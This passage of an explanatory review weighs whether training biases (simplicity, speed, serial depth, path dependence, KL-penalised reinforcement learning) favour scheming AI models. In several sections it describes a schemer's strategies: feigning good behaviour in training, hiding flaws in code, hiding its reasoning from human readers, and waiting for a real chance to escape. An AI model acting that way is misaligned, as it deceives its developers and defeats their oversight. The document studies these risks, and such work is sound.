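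Carlsmith also argues that if SGD strongly favours simple goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that goal were "maximise hydrogen", a model trained only on collecting gold coins should end up with it. He doubts this, and notes that in most stories about schemers, their goals are related to their training. One could reply that concepts that matter in training become simpler to pursue, but this would also favour models that pursue the developers' aim or reward, which matter in training more than almost anything else.

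Strong pressure towards simplicity could remove the motive for scheming, because behaving well in training wouldn't protect a model's goals if SGD kept replacing them with simpler ones.

Carlsmith also asks why a bias towards simplicity should extend to goals. The bias may help networks learn about the world because real patterns tend to be simple. There is no true goal for a network to discover in the same way, so a preference for simple goals would have to be a side effect of the bias that helps it learn about the world.

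### Belrose and Pope's positive case

Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, then "schemers are simpler" only repeats that schemers are more likely. They prefer to look at the biases that networks are known to have. They think the bias towards low-frequency, slowly varying functions counts against scheming, because a schemer has to behave well for a long time and then change dramatically when a subtle cue reveals that it is outside a test environment and could escape.

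They state this argument in two sentences and don't test it. One difficulty is that small changes in a prompt often call for large changes in the response. If a user asks for a translation into German instead of French, nearly every word of the answer changes. Networks learn to make such large changes because training rewards them. It doesn't reward a schemer's change of behaviour, so the bias could still matter for schemers. How much it matters depends on which part of the network has to make the abrupt change.

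A language model turns its input into learned features, which are internal quantities that track things such as which language the user wants. Suppose one of these features is near 0 in tests and near 1 in real use. A schemer's bad behaviour could increase gradually with this feature, even if a single word in the input moves the feature from 0 to 1. The abrupt change would then occur when the model computes the feature, and an honest model with the same understanding of its situation would compute it too. The honest model's behaviour would not change with the feature, which is smoother than a gradual increase, so the bias would still favour honesty, but perhaps only slightly.

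Rare changes in behaviour also have little effect on some common measures of smoothness. Suppose a model looks for 20 cues, each present or absent, and misbehaves only when all 20 are present. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of cues, and changing a single cue can alter the model's behaviour in only 21 of them. The model's average sensitivity, which is the average number of cues that would each alter its behaviour if changed, is about 0.00004. A model that always behaves well has an average sensitivity of 0, and one that misbehaves whenever the first cue is present has an average sensitivity of 1. By this measure, a schemer that waits for a rare opportunity is almost as smooth as an honest model.

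The argument from smoothness is stronger for situations that training never covers. If a model has always behaved well but has never had a real chance to escape, the smoothest continuation is to keep behaving well when it gets one. This is reassuring if networks mainly extend their past behaviour to new cases, but less so if a model chooses each action by planning towards a goal, because its plan can change sharply when a new option appears.

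Belrose and Pope also compare networks to regions of the brain. The brain's language region doesn't pretend to model language while pursuing a hidden objective. But that region lacks the awareness of being selected and the long-term plans that Carlsmith says a schemer needs. The comparison suits a network that only predicts text more than it suits an agent that carries out long tasks. A commenter on their post noted that whole humans do misrepresent themselves under selection pressure, for example in job interviews and election campaigns. Another participant answered that humans can do this because they already reason about consequences in the right way, and that the dispute is over whether AI systems will learn to do so.

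### A second parody

Belrose and Pope construct another argument about overfitting, this time to discredit the appeal to simplicity. In this argument, a network that generalises has to do complicated things on new inputs, whereas one that overfits can do something very simple, such as always giving the same answer. Overfitting would therefore be simpler, and SGD should prefer it.

In a reply, Carlsmith said it didn't seem simple to him to fit the training data and then switch to a completely different function. The addition experiment by Caballero and colleagues shows how much extra information the switch can require. A network that adds correctly on the 992 training problems and answers 0 to everything else has to tell those problems apart from the other 100 million or so. If the experimenters picked the training problems at random, a list of them takes about 18,000 bits, and a network that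 always adds doesn't need the list.

The same point holds for volume in weight space. If each bit that a network must store halves the number of suitable weight settings, as in the toy model of 20-bit programs, storing the list reduces the overfitting network's share of that volume by a factor of 2^18,000, which its simple behaviour on new inputs can't offset.

A schemer doesn't obviously need such a list. "Pursue paperclips, and behave well for as long as that helps" covers both training and escape, so the parody doesn't refute Hubinger's comparison, but it does illustrate a mistake that the comparison might contain. The constant answer is simple only if we ignore what it takes to know when to give it, and a schemer's goal might likewise be simple only if we ignore the machinery that turns it into good behaviour.

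### The malign Solomonoff prior

Belrose and Pope say that no plausible account of inductive bias supports scheming. They suggest that the literature was inspired by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's speculations about Solomonoff induction, the idealised prediction method that favours short programs.

Solomonoff induction doesn't penalise programs for running a long time. A short program could therefore simulate a universe with simple laws for billions of years, until intelligent life evolves in it. Its inhabitants might work out that someone outside is using their universe to make predictions. They could then arrange for it to give correct predictions until a false one would help them gain influence outside. Such a program would be a schemer, and it might be shorter than an honest program that makes the same correct predictions. People who find this plausible call the Solomonoff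 prior "malign".

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes this conclusion even for the idealised method. He argues that with enough data the method predicts as well as the best program available, so the simulated beings would lose their influence if they kept making false predictions. He adds that nobody can say how much data would be enough. Carlsmith thinks arguments about unlimited searches of this kind deserve little weight, if any.

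Belrose objects that a network is a circuit of fixed size and running time. This objection is stronger here, since the candidates don't include a program that simulates a universe for billions of years. Belrose would also reject arguments from priors that favour small circuits or fast programs, because neither size nor running time varies during training.

When Hubinger said that he usually restricts such arguments to algorithms of a fixed size, Belrose asked for an example. One example is the toy model of 20-bit strings, in which short programs still come up more often. Valle Pérez and colleagues also sampled networks of a fixed size, and these strongly favoured simple functions. So fixing the size of the circuit rules out the simulated universe, but still allows a preference for simple solutions among those that fit. An ordinary schemer might well fit, because Hubinger's comparison doesn't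 require it to run for an enormous time.

Another commenter objected that worries about scheming are much older than Christiano's posts and that arguments about machine learning never involve simulated universes. Hubinger also denied that his belief in deceptive alignment rests on Solomonoff induction. He compared the mathematics to a proof checker, which can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true. Belrose thought that using an obviously wrong formalism was worse than using none.

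### Can low-level biases tell us about scheming?

The results on frequency bias describe how a network's outputs vary with its inputs, but whether a model is scheming depends on why it behaves as it does. Hubinger admitted that it is hard to infer a model's reasons from such results. Belrose and Pope face the same difficulty when they argue from a bias towards smooth functions that a model won't suddenly betray its developers.

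Hubinger connects a network's weights to its behaviour through the algorithm the network carries out. One critic suspected that this was the real disagreement, and denied that there is any fact about which algorithm a network carries out beyond its weights and the function they compute. If the critic is right, the length of a schemer's algorithm has no definite value, and we can't use a bias towards short algorithms to judge whether to expect schemers. Carlsmith counts parameters, which avoids the choice of programming language, but we still have to say which parameters make up the goal.

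A participant also raised the problem in a discussion of research on steering how language models generalise, asking whether "inductive bias" normally refers to something much less abstract than scheming. The researcher agreed, and said this was a reason to avoid the term and study directly which tendencies models acquire. On this view, a theory of those tendencies should be consistent with what we know about simpler networks, but we shouldn't expect to derive it from that knowledge alone.

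## Would a bias towards fast computation count against schemers?

Scheming takes extra reasoning, because a schemer has to work out that doing the task well serves some other goal, and then keep judging whether it is time to stop behaving well. An honest model can go straight from its goal to the task. If training favours models that reach their answers in fewer steps, it should therefore disfavour schemers. Hubinger expects simplicity to favour schemers, but accepts in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that speed is the one respect in which they are at a disadvantage.

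### What a schemer has to work out

Carlsmith thinks deciding to behave well probably takes little computation, because the model only has to notice that earning reward protects its goals. Checking for a chance to escape seems to take more, because developers may stage false opportunities. He compares the schemer's position to planning a crime in a surveillance state, where the police try to trick people into breaking the law and control much of what those people see. A schemer that thinks too much about this does worse at its task and loses reward. One that is too cautious gives humans more time to solve the alignment problem, and may help them do it.

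A schemer might also sabotage its developers' work before it escapes, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes. It would then need extra computation to keep its cover story consistent, much as a murderer has to invent an alibi and stick to it while an innocent suspect can just remember the evening. But a schemer doesn't have to sabotage anything, and a patient one can act exactly like a model that wants reward until an obvious opportunity arrives. People also often deceive each other successfully, and deception is easy for someone much more capable than the people they deceive, such as an adult bluffing children in a game.

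### Putting a price on running time

One standard way to combine simplicity with speed, which goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, is to score a program by

length in bits + log₂(running time)

and to halve its prior probability for every extra point. A program that runs for twice as long then pays the same penalty as one that is a single bit longer.

This penalty is too mild to support the speed argument. If an honest model takes 10,000 steps and a schemer takes 10,010, the schemer's added penalty is log₂(1.001), or about 0.0014 bits. The schemer would have to run about 2^50 times as long as the honest model to cancel its 50-bit advantage in Carlsmith's example of a numbered database of concepts. A harsher prior that halved the probability for every step would penalize the same ten extra steps by 10 bits. So whether a speed bias in training would count against schemers depends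 on how steep the bias is.

Neither formula describes a real network directly, since developers fix its size and running time before training, as Belrose objected. Speed could still matter in other ways. The number of layers limits how long a chain of reasoning can be, SGD might learn short chains more easily than long ones, and developers can give lower rewards for long written answers.

### The limit that depth sets

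A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It produces each token by running once through its layers in order, which is called a forward pass. Each layer can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of reasoning can happen within a pass.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on how many steps a network can perform in sequence between points that humans can read, such as the input and the next token. They describe the network as a circuit in which each part combines at most two numbers, and count the steps along the longest path between those points. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. For Google's Gemma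 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The true figures could be lower, since a more efficient circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a similar measure and find that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps. For a standard transformer, their formula is roughly

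layers × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

where *d* is the width of the model's internal state and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 82 steps, and a model with 120 layers has a depth of 9,840. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

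A limit on the number of steps does not create a preference for using fewer of them. If 10,000 steps are available, a model that needs 9,000 is no worse off than one that needs 100. The limit counts against schemers only if their extra reasoning takes up steps that they need for the task. It may not, because a layer does many computations in parallel, and one part of it could process the model's long-term goal while the rest works on the user's question.

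### Does training favour short chains?

The idea that deep networks mostly rely on short computations dates from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), by Veit, Wilber and Belongie. In a residual network, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. A signal can therefore pass through a layer or skip it, so a network with 50 layers contains 2^50 routes from input to output. On this view, the network works like a large collection of shallower networks. *On residual network depth* (2025) explains that relatively short routes therefore dominate the gradients, which SGD uses to update the weights. This could make short chains of computation easier to learn.

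Transformers are residual networks too. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B, then ran them again with one layer skipped and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. Layers in the first half of the network strongly influenced later ones. Layers in the second half still affected the next token, but had little effect on one another and almost none on the processing of future tokens. They seemed to be refining a prediction that the model had mostly made already.

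Csordás and colleagues also looked for signs that harder problems use more layers, and found none. When they compared a shallow model with a deeper one, each layer best matched the layer at the same relative depth in the other model, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from how error falls as models get deeper. The pattern suggests that many layers do nearly the same job and average out one another's errors.

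*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found no systematic difference in how much of their depth models used on easy and hard tasks. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) got partly conflicting results from a more controlled test, in which the model reads a short story about a family and must combine two to five relationships to name another.

Even very short internal chains can be hard to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a two-step question that required them to follow a link from one person to another and then recall the second person's birth year. Guessing would score 33.3%. With no other text in the way, every type of model scored within 5 points of that except the transformers with 8 billion weights, which had trained on a trillion tokens.

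However, *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) found that layers come to depend on one another more as pretraining goes on. The paper isolates what two layers compute only together by taking the result of running both, subtracting the result of running each alone, and adding back the original input. The method extends to larger groups. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the joint effect of six neighbouring layers grew during pretraining from 0.02 to 1.40 times the size of the last layer's output. Across seven models, removing these joint effects always harmed predictions more than removing a random change of the same size.

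These results are compatible, since layers can depend heavily on their neighbours without forming longer chains for harder problems. They suggest that pretraining builds internal chains, but that long ones are difficult to learn. This is weak evidence against schemers, because an honest model that can plan also needs chains of reasoning, and a schemer needs only a few extra steps. A test of the speed argument would have to compare two models that earn the same reward with chains of different lengths, and none of these studies does so.

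### What written reasoning changes

Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a model can build on its earlier conclusions and take more steps than a single pass allows. Sheffield and colleagues note that developers have mostly lengthened reasoning this way instead of making models deeper.

Scheming takes up a much smaller share of a model's computation when the model writes many tokens. A model with 10,000 steps per forward pass that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to 100 million steps in sequence, so ten extra steps for scheming would be one ten-millionth of the total. Even if a schemer wrote 100 tokens to remind itself why it should behave, they would be only 1% of its output.

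But people can read those 100 tokens, so a schemer that wants to hide its reasoning has to fit each part into a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve some problems, including a standard form of planning. A schemer might therefore have to write down an elaborate escape plan, but it's not clear that it would have to write down "behave well for now". Hubinger also warns that a schemer can write whatever will convince its readers while remaining deceptive in each pass.

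This protection depends on the model's design. Some experimental models pass their internal states forward instead of text, which lets them reason at length without writing anything readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. It calculates a limit of about 608,000 hidden steps if people can't read the intermediate states and about 24,000 if they can, compared with about 21,000 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model.

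Developers can also penalise long reasoning by subtracting from the reward for each token. This selects by reward, not inductive bias, because schemers that write more than honest models would no longer get as much reward. SGD might then remove the scheming or teach the model to scheme without writing about it, and either change would raise the reward equally.

Hubinger thinks pressure for short reasoning on every input could help against deception, because on easy inputs any thought about deception is wasted. On hard inputs, the model has to reason at length anyway, and deception might still be the easiest way to do well. He therefore guesses that a model under this pressure would be deceptive on some inputs and not on others.

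A model could also save computation by storing its decision to behave well. Carlsmith replies that the stored decision would take up space, much as a more complicated goal would. SGD might even keep the decision, since it produces good behaviour, and remove the long-term goal that led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

### Weighing speed against simplicity

Carlsmith uses a rough calculation to compare the effects of speed and simplicity. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers and fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence. If a schemer needs at least ten of those steps to decide to behave well, and only then starts working towards reward, it loses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used to earn reward. He estimated earlier that a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of a model's weights. He would find it strange if the smaller saving mattered more, so his best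 guess is that speed counts against schemers more than simplicity counts in their favor.

The ratio of 1,000 to 1 between these percentages doesn't give the odds, because they are shares of different things. The 0.1% is also very uncertain. It assumes that Carlsmith's ten steps take up one layer out of 1,000. In the 120-layer transformer above, a step is a single operation such as an addition, and a thought like "good behaviour will protect my goals" surely takes more than one. If each of ten thoughts took a whole layer, they would use 8% of the model's depth. But if the rest of each layer could work on the task at the same time, the thoughts might take almost no depth away from the task. Carlsmith warns that the calculation may not hold for models that reason in parallel, have a memory or feed their results back into earlier layers.

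To compare speed and simplicity, we need to express both in the same unit, such as the nat, a unit of information (one bit is about 0.69 nats). Suppose, for illustration, that a schemer's extra reasoning raises its prediction error by one billionth of a nat per token. Over a trillion tokens, the extra error adds up to 1,000 nats. A goal that is 50 bits shorter gives the schemer an advantage of only about 35 nats, however much data there is. A Bayesian learner would therefore strongly favour the honest model, by the same logic as in Watanabe's free-energy formula.

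| Extra error per example | Number of examples | Total cost of scheming | Model favoured if the schemer's goal is 50 bits shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth of a nat | 1 trillion | 1,000 nats | Honest |
| One hundred-billionth of a nat | 1 trillion | 10 nats | Schemer |
| One billionth of a nat | 1 million | 0.001 nats | Schemer |

Nobody knows the right values for the table. No one has measured whether scheming raises a model's error, and the 50 bits come from a made-up database. The number of examples is uncertain too. A trillion is realistic for the tokens in pretraining, but schemers seem more likely to arise later, when the model carries out tasks for reward and receives far fewer scores. In the last row, the same tiny increase in error is negligible over a million scored tasks.

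SGD may also be unable to detect such small differences. It adjusts one model using a noisy sample at a time, rather than comparing two finished models on a trillion tokens. If the error on individual tokens typically varies by about 2 nats, the average over a million independent tokens still varies by about 0.002 nats from sample to sample, which is two million times the assumed increase in error from scheming. Some of this noise would cancel over a long run, but we don't know whether enough would.

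Carlsmith argues more generally that both effects could easily be too small to matter. A difference of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in weights may matter less than how much reasoning developers let a model write, or how early they stop training. He uses "slack" to mean how much imperfection training allows. With a lot of slack, we learn little from either speed or simplicity, and our estimate of the chance of scheming stays close to where it started.

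### Can the smallest circuit be a schemer?

A weak preference for speed may make no noticeable difference, but would an extremely strong one rule out schemers? Paul Christiano posed a version of this problem in *Open question* (2018), where he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his term for roughly what others call a schemer.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that predicts well couldn't contain a daemon. If a circuit uses complex reasoning to decide whether to predict well, we could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and would never decide to predict badly. This argument is hard to turn into a proof because the parts of a circuit can be tangled together. A daemon could even be encrypted, in which case no efficient procedure could find the part to cut out, even if a smaller circuit exists.

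Hubinger argued for the opposite answer in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). The quickest way to handle a wide range of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these training examples" might be to run a learning algorithm on the examples and use the model it finds. The circuit as a whole would be as small as possible, but the model it finds for each task need not be the smallest for that task. If the model for even one task is deceptive, the smallest circuit for the whole collection behaves deceptively on that task.

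One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn anything when it could contain the right answers from the start. The commenter argued that people use learning when they don't know how to write a good solution directly, and that a search for the smallest circuit doesn't have this limitation. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of tasks, whereas a learning algorithm doesn't. For a large enough collection of problems, such as finding the lowest points of many different curves, he expected the smallest circuit to use something like gradient descent. The commenter agreed about the table but still expected a collection of good shortcuts to be smaller than a learning algorithm.

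Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the definition of deception. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, we can combine the tasks into a single task whose smallest circuit also has that property. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had made it seem, but said he believed its assumptions because of the story about learning. So his argument shows how a preference for small circuits could fail to prevent deception, but doesn't establish that it would fail.

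Christiano wrote that the question had little importance in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods have a strong bias towards simplicity, but he hoped that working on it would produce ideas for harder problems.

### What a strong speed bias would cost

Hubinger objects to relying on a speed bias because a strong one would make models less capable. Developers build larger models because the extra computation lets the models find simpler solutions that work better on new data. As evidence he points to "double descent", a pattern in which a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises again, and then falls a second time. In the graph he uses, which shows translation models, the error peaks at about the size where a model can only just fit its training data, so choosing the smallest model that fits would mean choosing the worst one shown.

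Carlsmith reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who pointed out that current models don't fit all their training data. The graph is also indirect evidence about speed, because it compares models by the size of their internal representation, and a wider model does more computation at once without necessarily taking more steps in sequence.

The objection is strongest against a bias that outweighs everything else. Carlsmith notes that if a schemer loses more in speed than it gains in simplicity, speed only needs to matter somewhat. Developers could put models under more time pressure, limit their computation, make them plan in readable text, or stage more convincing traps so that schemers have to think harder about each opportunity. Some of these measures come close to using less capable models, which Carlsmith agrees would also reduce the risk of scheming.

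## Does the route that training takes matter more than the prior?

Simplicity and speed are properties of finished networks. SGD builds a network through many small changes, so it may never reach the solution that a comparison of finished networks would favour. Hubinger uses the term "path dependence" for the extent to which the final model depends on the steps that led to it.

### Two pictures of training

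*How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes two extremes of path dependence. With low path dependence, similar training runs end in nearly the same model whatever happens early on, so we could predict the result from the training data and the general biases of SGD. With high path dependence, early steps limit what can follow, and two runs on the same data can produce very different models. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence, but expects the truth to be somewhere in between.

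His evidence for low path dependence includes "grokking", in which a network learning arithmetic goes for a long time without finding the general rule, then settles on an algorithm that is always right. The network's earlier behavior seems to make no difference to the outcome. He also cites Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD mostly selects the functions that random sampling would.

On the other side, researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT many times on the same data. Some of the resulting models generalised in the same way, while others generalised quite differently. Reinforcement learning can be even less predictable, because with the same set-up a model may learn a task on one run and almost nothing on the next.

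Carlsmith doubts that this evidence separates the two pictures, because "path dependence" covers several things. The BERT results show that chance differences between runs can matter. But random sampling would also give different functions on different draws, so the results don't conflict with those of Mingard and colleagues. Grokking is ambiguous too. Every run might arrive at the same algorithm because it is the only one SGD can build step by step.

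The route that training takes matters for scheming if building a model in small steps puts some models out of reach. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, where animals may lack wheels because no series of small, useful changes leads to one. He guesses that the route does matter for SGD, and that scheming is more likely if it does. He thinks a comparison of finished models favours non-schemers because they need less reasoning, so the most likely way to get a schemer is for a suitable goal to arise early in training and for SGD never to remove it.

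### Short rules that are hard to learn

The sparse parity problem shows how training can fail to find a simple solution. Each input is a string of 100 random bits. The correct answer is whether ten particular bits contain an even number of 1s, and the network isn't given their positions.

There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so it takes only 44 bits to specify the right ones. Each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates, so a learner that could compare them all would almost always be left with only the right set after sixty examples.

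Gradient descent can't compare candidates this way. A network that uses nine of the ten positions still does no better than chance, because the remaining bit reverses the answer half the time. Partial solutions don't reduce the error, so SGD has almost no signal to follow.

A longer rule can be easier to learn than a shorter one. For example, when each input is +1 or −1 at random, the sum x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 can be easier to learn than the product x1x2x3. The table gives the lowest average squared error that a network can reach on each target with the inputs it has learned to use.

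| Inputs used | Error for x1x2x3 | Error for x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| x1 | 1 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 0 | 0 |

Each new input the network uses reduces its error on the sum, but its error on the product doesn't fall until it uses all three. A target's "leap complexity" is the largest number of new inputs the network must start using at once to reduce the error. It is 1 for the sum and 3 for the product.

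Training might have to make a large leap to produce a schemer. If situational awareness, a long-term goal and the decision to earn reward for the sake of that goal raised reward only in combination, SGD would have as little gradient signal to follow as it does in sparse parity. But planning and situational awareness are also useful to an agent for other reasons, so training may produce both anyway. The only remaining step could then be a change to the model's goal.

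In an online discussion of this literature, one researcher argued that neither the simplicity prior nor the speed prior accounts for learnability. For example, evolution gave us eyes instead of cameras because it could build eyes in stages, not because eyes have a shorter description. The researcher knew of work on learnability only in very simplified settings, and thought that work was not close to supporting detailed claims about the probability of deception.

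Bushnaq agreed that gradient descent is different, since his own results on volume in weight space are for Bayesian learning. With gradient descent, whether training finds a solution depends on the solution's total volume and also on how much volume each of its building blocks occupies in the region that training can search at a given moment.

### Lengthening a goal instead of correcting it

Hubinger's argument for scheming under high path dependence concerns such building blocks. Early in training, a model picks up rough substitutes for what its developers want. For example, agents trained on CoinRun learned to go right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. More varied levels would then improve the model's goals and its knowledge of the world at the same time. Improving either one brings diminishing returns, so Hubinger doesn't expect SGD to perfect the goals before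 the model understands its training.

At that point, the model has learned what training rewards, but its goals don't fully use this knowledge. SGD could fix this by correcting the goals or by replacing them with a reference to what the developers want, as in the Luther model. Hubinger expects either change to be slow, because every slightly wrong version loses some reward.

SGD could instead keep the existing goal and remove its time limit. A model whose goal was to get gold coins in this episode would then have the goal of getting them indefinitely, and its existing planning ability would lead it to scheme. The content of the goal would no longer affect reward, so SGD would exert no pressure to correct it.

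Carlsmith questions whether SGD could remove a time limit from a model's goal. In English this is a single edit, but SGD adjusts weights gradually, and the small changes along the way must raise reward.

SGD may get no signal to make a model care more about what happens after training if the increase is too small to change its behaviour. Suppose good behaviour costs the model one coin now and brings an expected ten coins after training. Let *w* be the weight the model gives those later coins. Good behaviour is worth it only if *w* is above 0.1. If the model always takes the better option, raising *w* from 0 to 0.01 doesn't change its behaviour, so SGD gets no signal.

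But language models choose among outputs with some randomness. If the probability of good behaviour is 1/(1 + e^(1 − 10*w*)), the same small change raises it from 26.9% to 28.9%, which gives SGD a gradient to follow. The objection is therefore stronger for a model that almost always chooses the same output than for one whose choices often vary. Carlsmith doesn't rule out a gradual route either, since a network has so many weights to adjust.

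Even if SGD can extend a goal's time horizon, correcting the goal may be just as easy, because earlier training has already pushed the model towards what training rewards. For example, if training rewards getting gold coins and the model wants round gold objects, making it want gold coins may be no bigger a change than making it want round gold objects over all future time. Correction has a further advantage if the model's "goal" is actually a collection of habits directed at the current episode, because SGD would have to redirect many of them to produce a long-term planner.

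The number of schemer goals matters here too. Carlsmith returns to Bob, who now has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones in his area. If all are scattered at random, the probability that the nearest is Chinese is 100/110, or about 91%. But if the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant district, having more of them hardly raises the chance that the nearest restaurant is Chinese. Schemer goals may be clustered in this way, since a model with short-term goals needs a longer time horizon to reach any of them.

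A model could also develop a long-term goal for reasons unrelated to scheming, perhaps because developers train it on long projects. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. Developers would have a chance to train the goal away while the model doesn't yet understand its training, because the model will pursue it openly and lose reward whenever the goal conflicts with the task. That chance may be brief, though, since pretraining on text already teaches a model a great deal about how AI training works.

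### What reinforcement learning inherits

Language models begin reinforcement learning with the knowledge and habits they acquired in pretraining. Developers often add a penalty for departing from this starting model. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives the output y, and q(y) the probability after training. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(q‖p)

The KL divergence, KL(q‖p), is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over the trained model's outputs. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible q. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a constant c enters the condition for the maximum:

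r(y) − β[ln(q(y)/p(y)) + 1] + c = 0

Here r(y) is the reward for y. Solving for q(y) shows that it is proportional to

p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

For two outputs A and B, this gives

q(A)/q(B) = p(A)/p(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If A and B earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their odds don't change.

Suppose the starting model acts like a schemer 1% of the time, like an honest model 4% of the time, and in some low-reward way the other 95%. The first two dispositions earn a reward of 1 and the last earns 0. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of each high-reward disposition against the low-reward one by e^10, or about 22,000. The trained model acts like a schemer about 20% of the time and like an honest model about 80% of the time, the same one-to-four ratio as before training.

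*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards that are either 1 or 0. As β approaches zero, the best distribution approaches the starting model's distribution with the failing outputs removed and the others scaled up. This is Bayesian updating with the starting model as the prior. So if this result describes real training, the prior that matters for reinforcement learning is mostly what pretraining produced.

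The formula describes only outputs, however, and a schemer may give exactly the same outputs as an honest model. The penalty would then not preserve the odds between them, because shifting from one to the other would leave KL(q‖p) unchanged. The calculation applies only if the two earn the same reward but differ in something the penalty covers, such as their written reasoning.

The rewards must also be very nearly equal. If β is 0.001 and the schemer earns 0.01 less, its odds fall by a further factor of 22,000. If it earned 0.01 more, it would be about 5,500 times as likely as the honest model, even though it started out less likely.

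Some developers leave out the penalty altogether. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that starting odds then tend to grow. In their idealised model, each outcome has its own adjustable score, and the logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. Two equally rewarded outcomes have the same a, so whichever is more common pulls further ahead. Applied to the same example, the equation gives a very different result.

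| Stage | Schemer | Honest | Low reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Best result with the penalty, β = 0.1 | 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| No penalty, once low-reward behaviour is down to 1% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 1% |

Training produces the honest disposition here only because that disposition started ahead. If the two starting figures were swapped, training would produce a schemer almost every time.

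Even with a penalty, training may not preserve the odds. Dymetman points out that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case a small β favours models that concentrate on a few successful outputs. In his toy example, one candidate succeeds 93% of the time and varies its answers almost exactly as the ideal distribution would. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The objective favours the second candidate when β is small enough.

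*ARMOR* (2026) gives a related reason. The usual KL penalty is high when a model gives outputs that the starting model rarely would, but low when it stops giving outputs that the starting model would. In the example above, the KL divergence is 3.0 for a model that keeps the ratio of one to four, 3.2 for one that becomes entirely honest, and 4.6 for one that becomes entirely a schemer. The penalty is therefore almost the same for a model that keeps both dispositions as for one that keeps only the more common one.

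### Does reinforcement learning stay close to where it started?

Experiments suggest that the route training takes often matters more than the prior. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for departing from the starting model.

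Both methods improved performance on the new tasks, but the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning making the model's own successful answers more likely, whereas training on supplied answers can move the model towards answers it would never have written.

One test of this explanation used a small network that had to tell odd digits from even ones. It could answer with any odd digit when shown an odd one, and any even digit when shown an even one, so many patterns of answers were fully correct. How much the network forgot of an earlier task depended closely on how far its answers had moved from the starting model's, whatever the training method. A network trained to imitate the fully correct pattern closest to the starting model's answers forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement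 learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning.

These results make it more plausible that a language model's motives after reinforcement learning resemble those it had before, but they don't show that the relative odds of equally rewarded motives stay fixed. In the example, a model can lose its less common disposition entirely and still be almost as close to its starting point as possible.

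A stronger penalty can help preserve variety, but how much it harms performance depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties of different strengths on a model with half a billion weights. On a planning task, the strongest penalty kept the variety of solutions at about its original level, and the model still did well. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts under the same penalty, compared with 82% under a method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training.

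### Selection by behaviour, plus a prior

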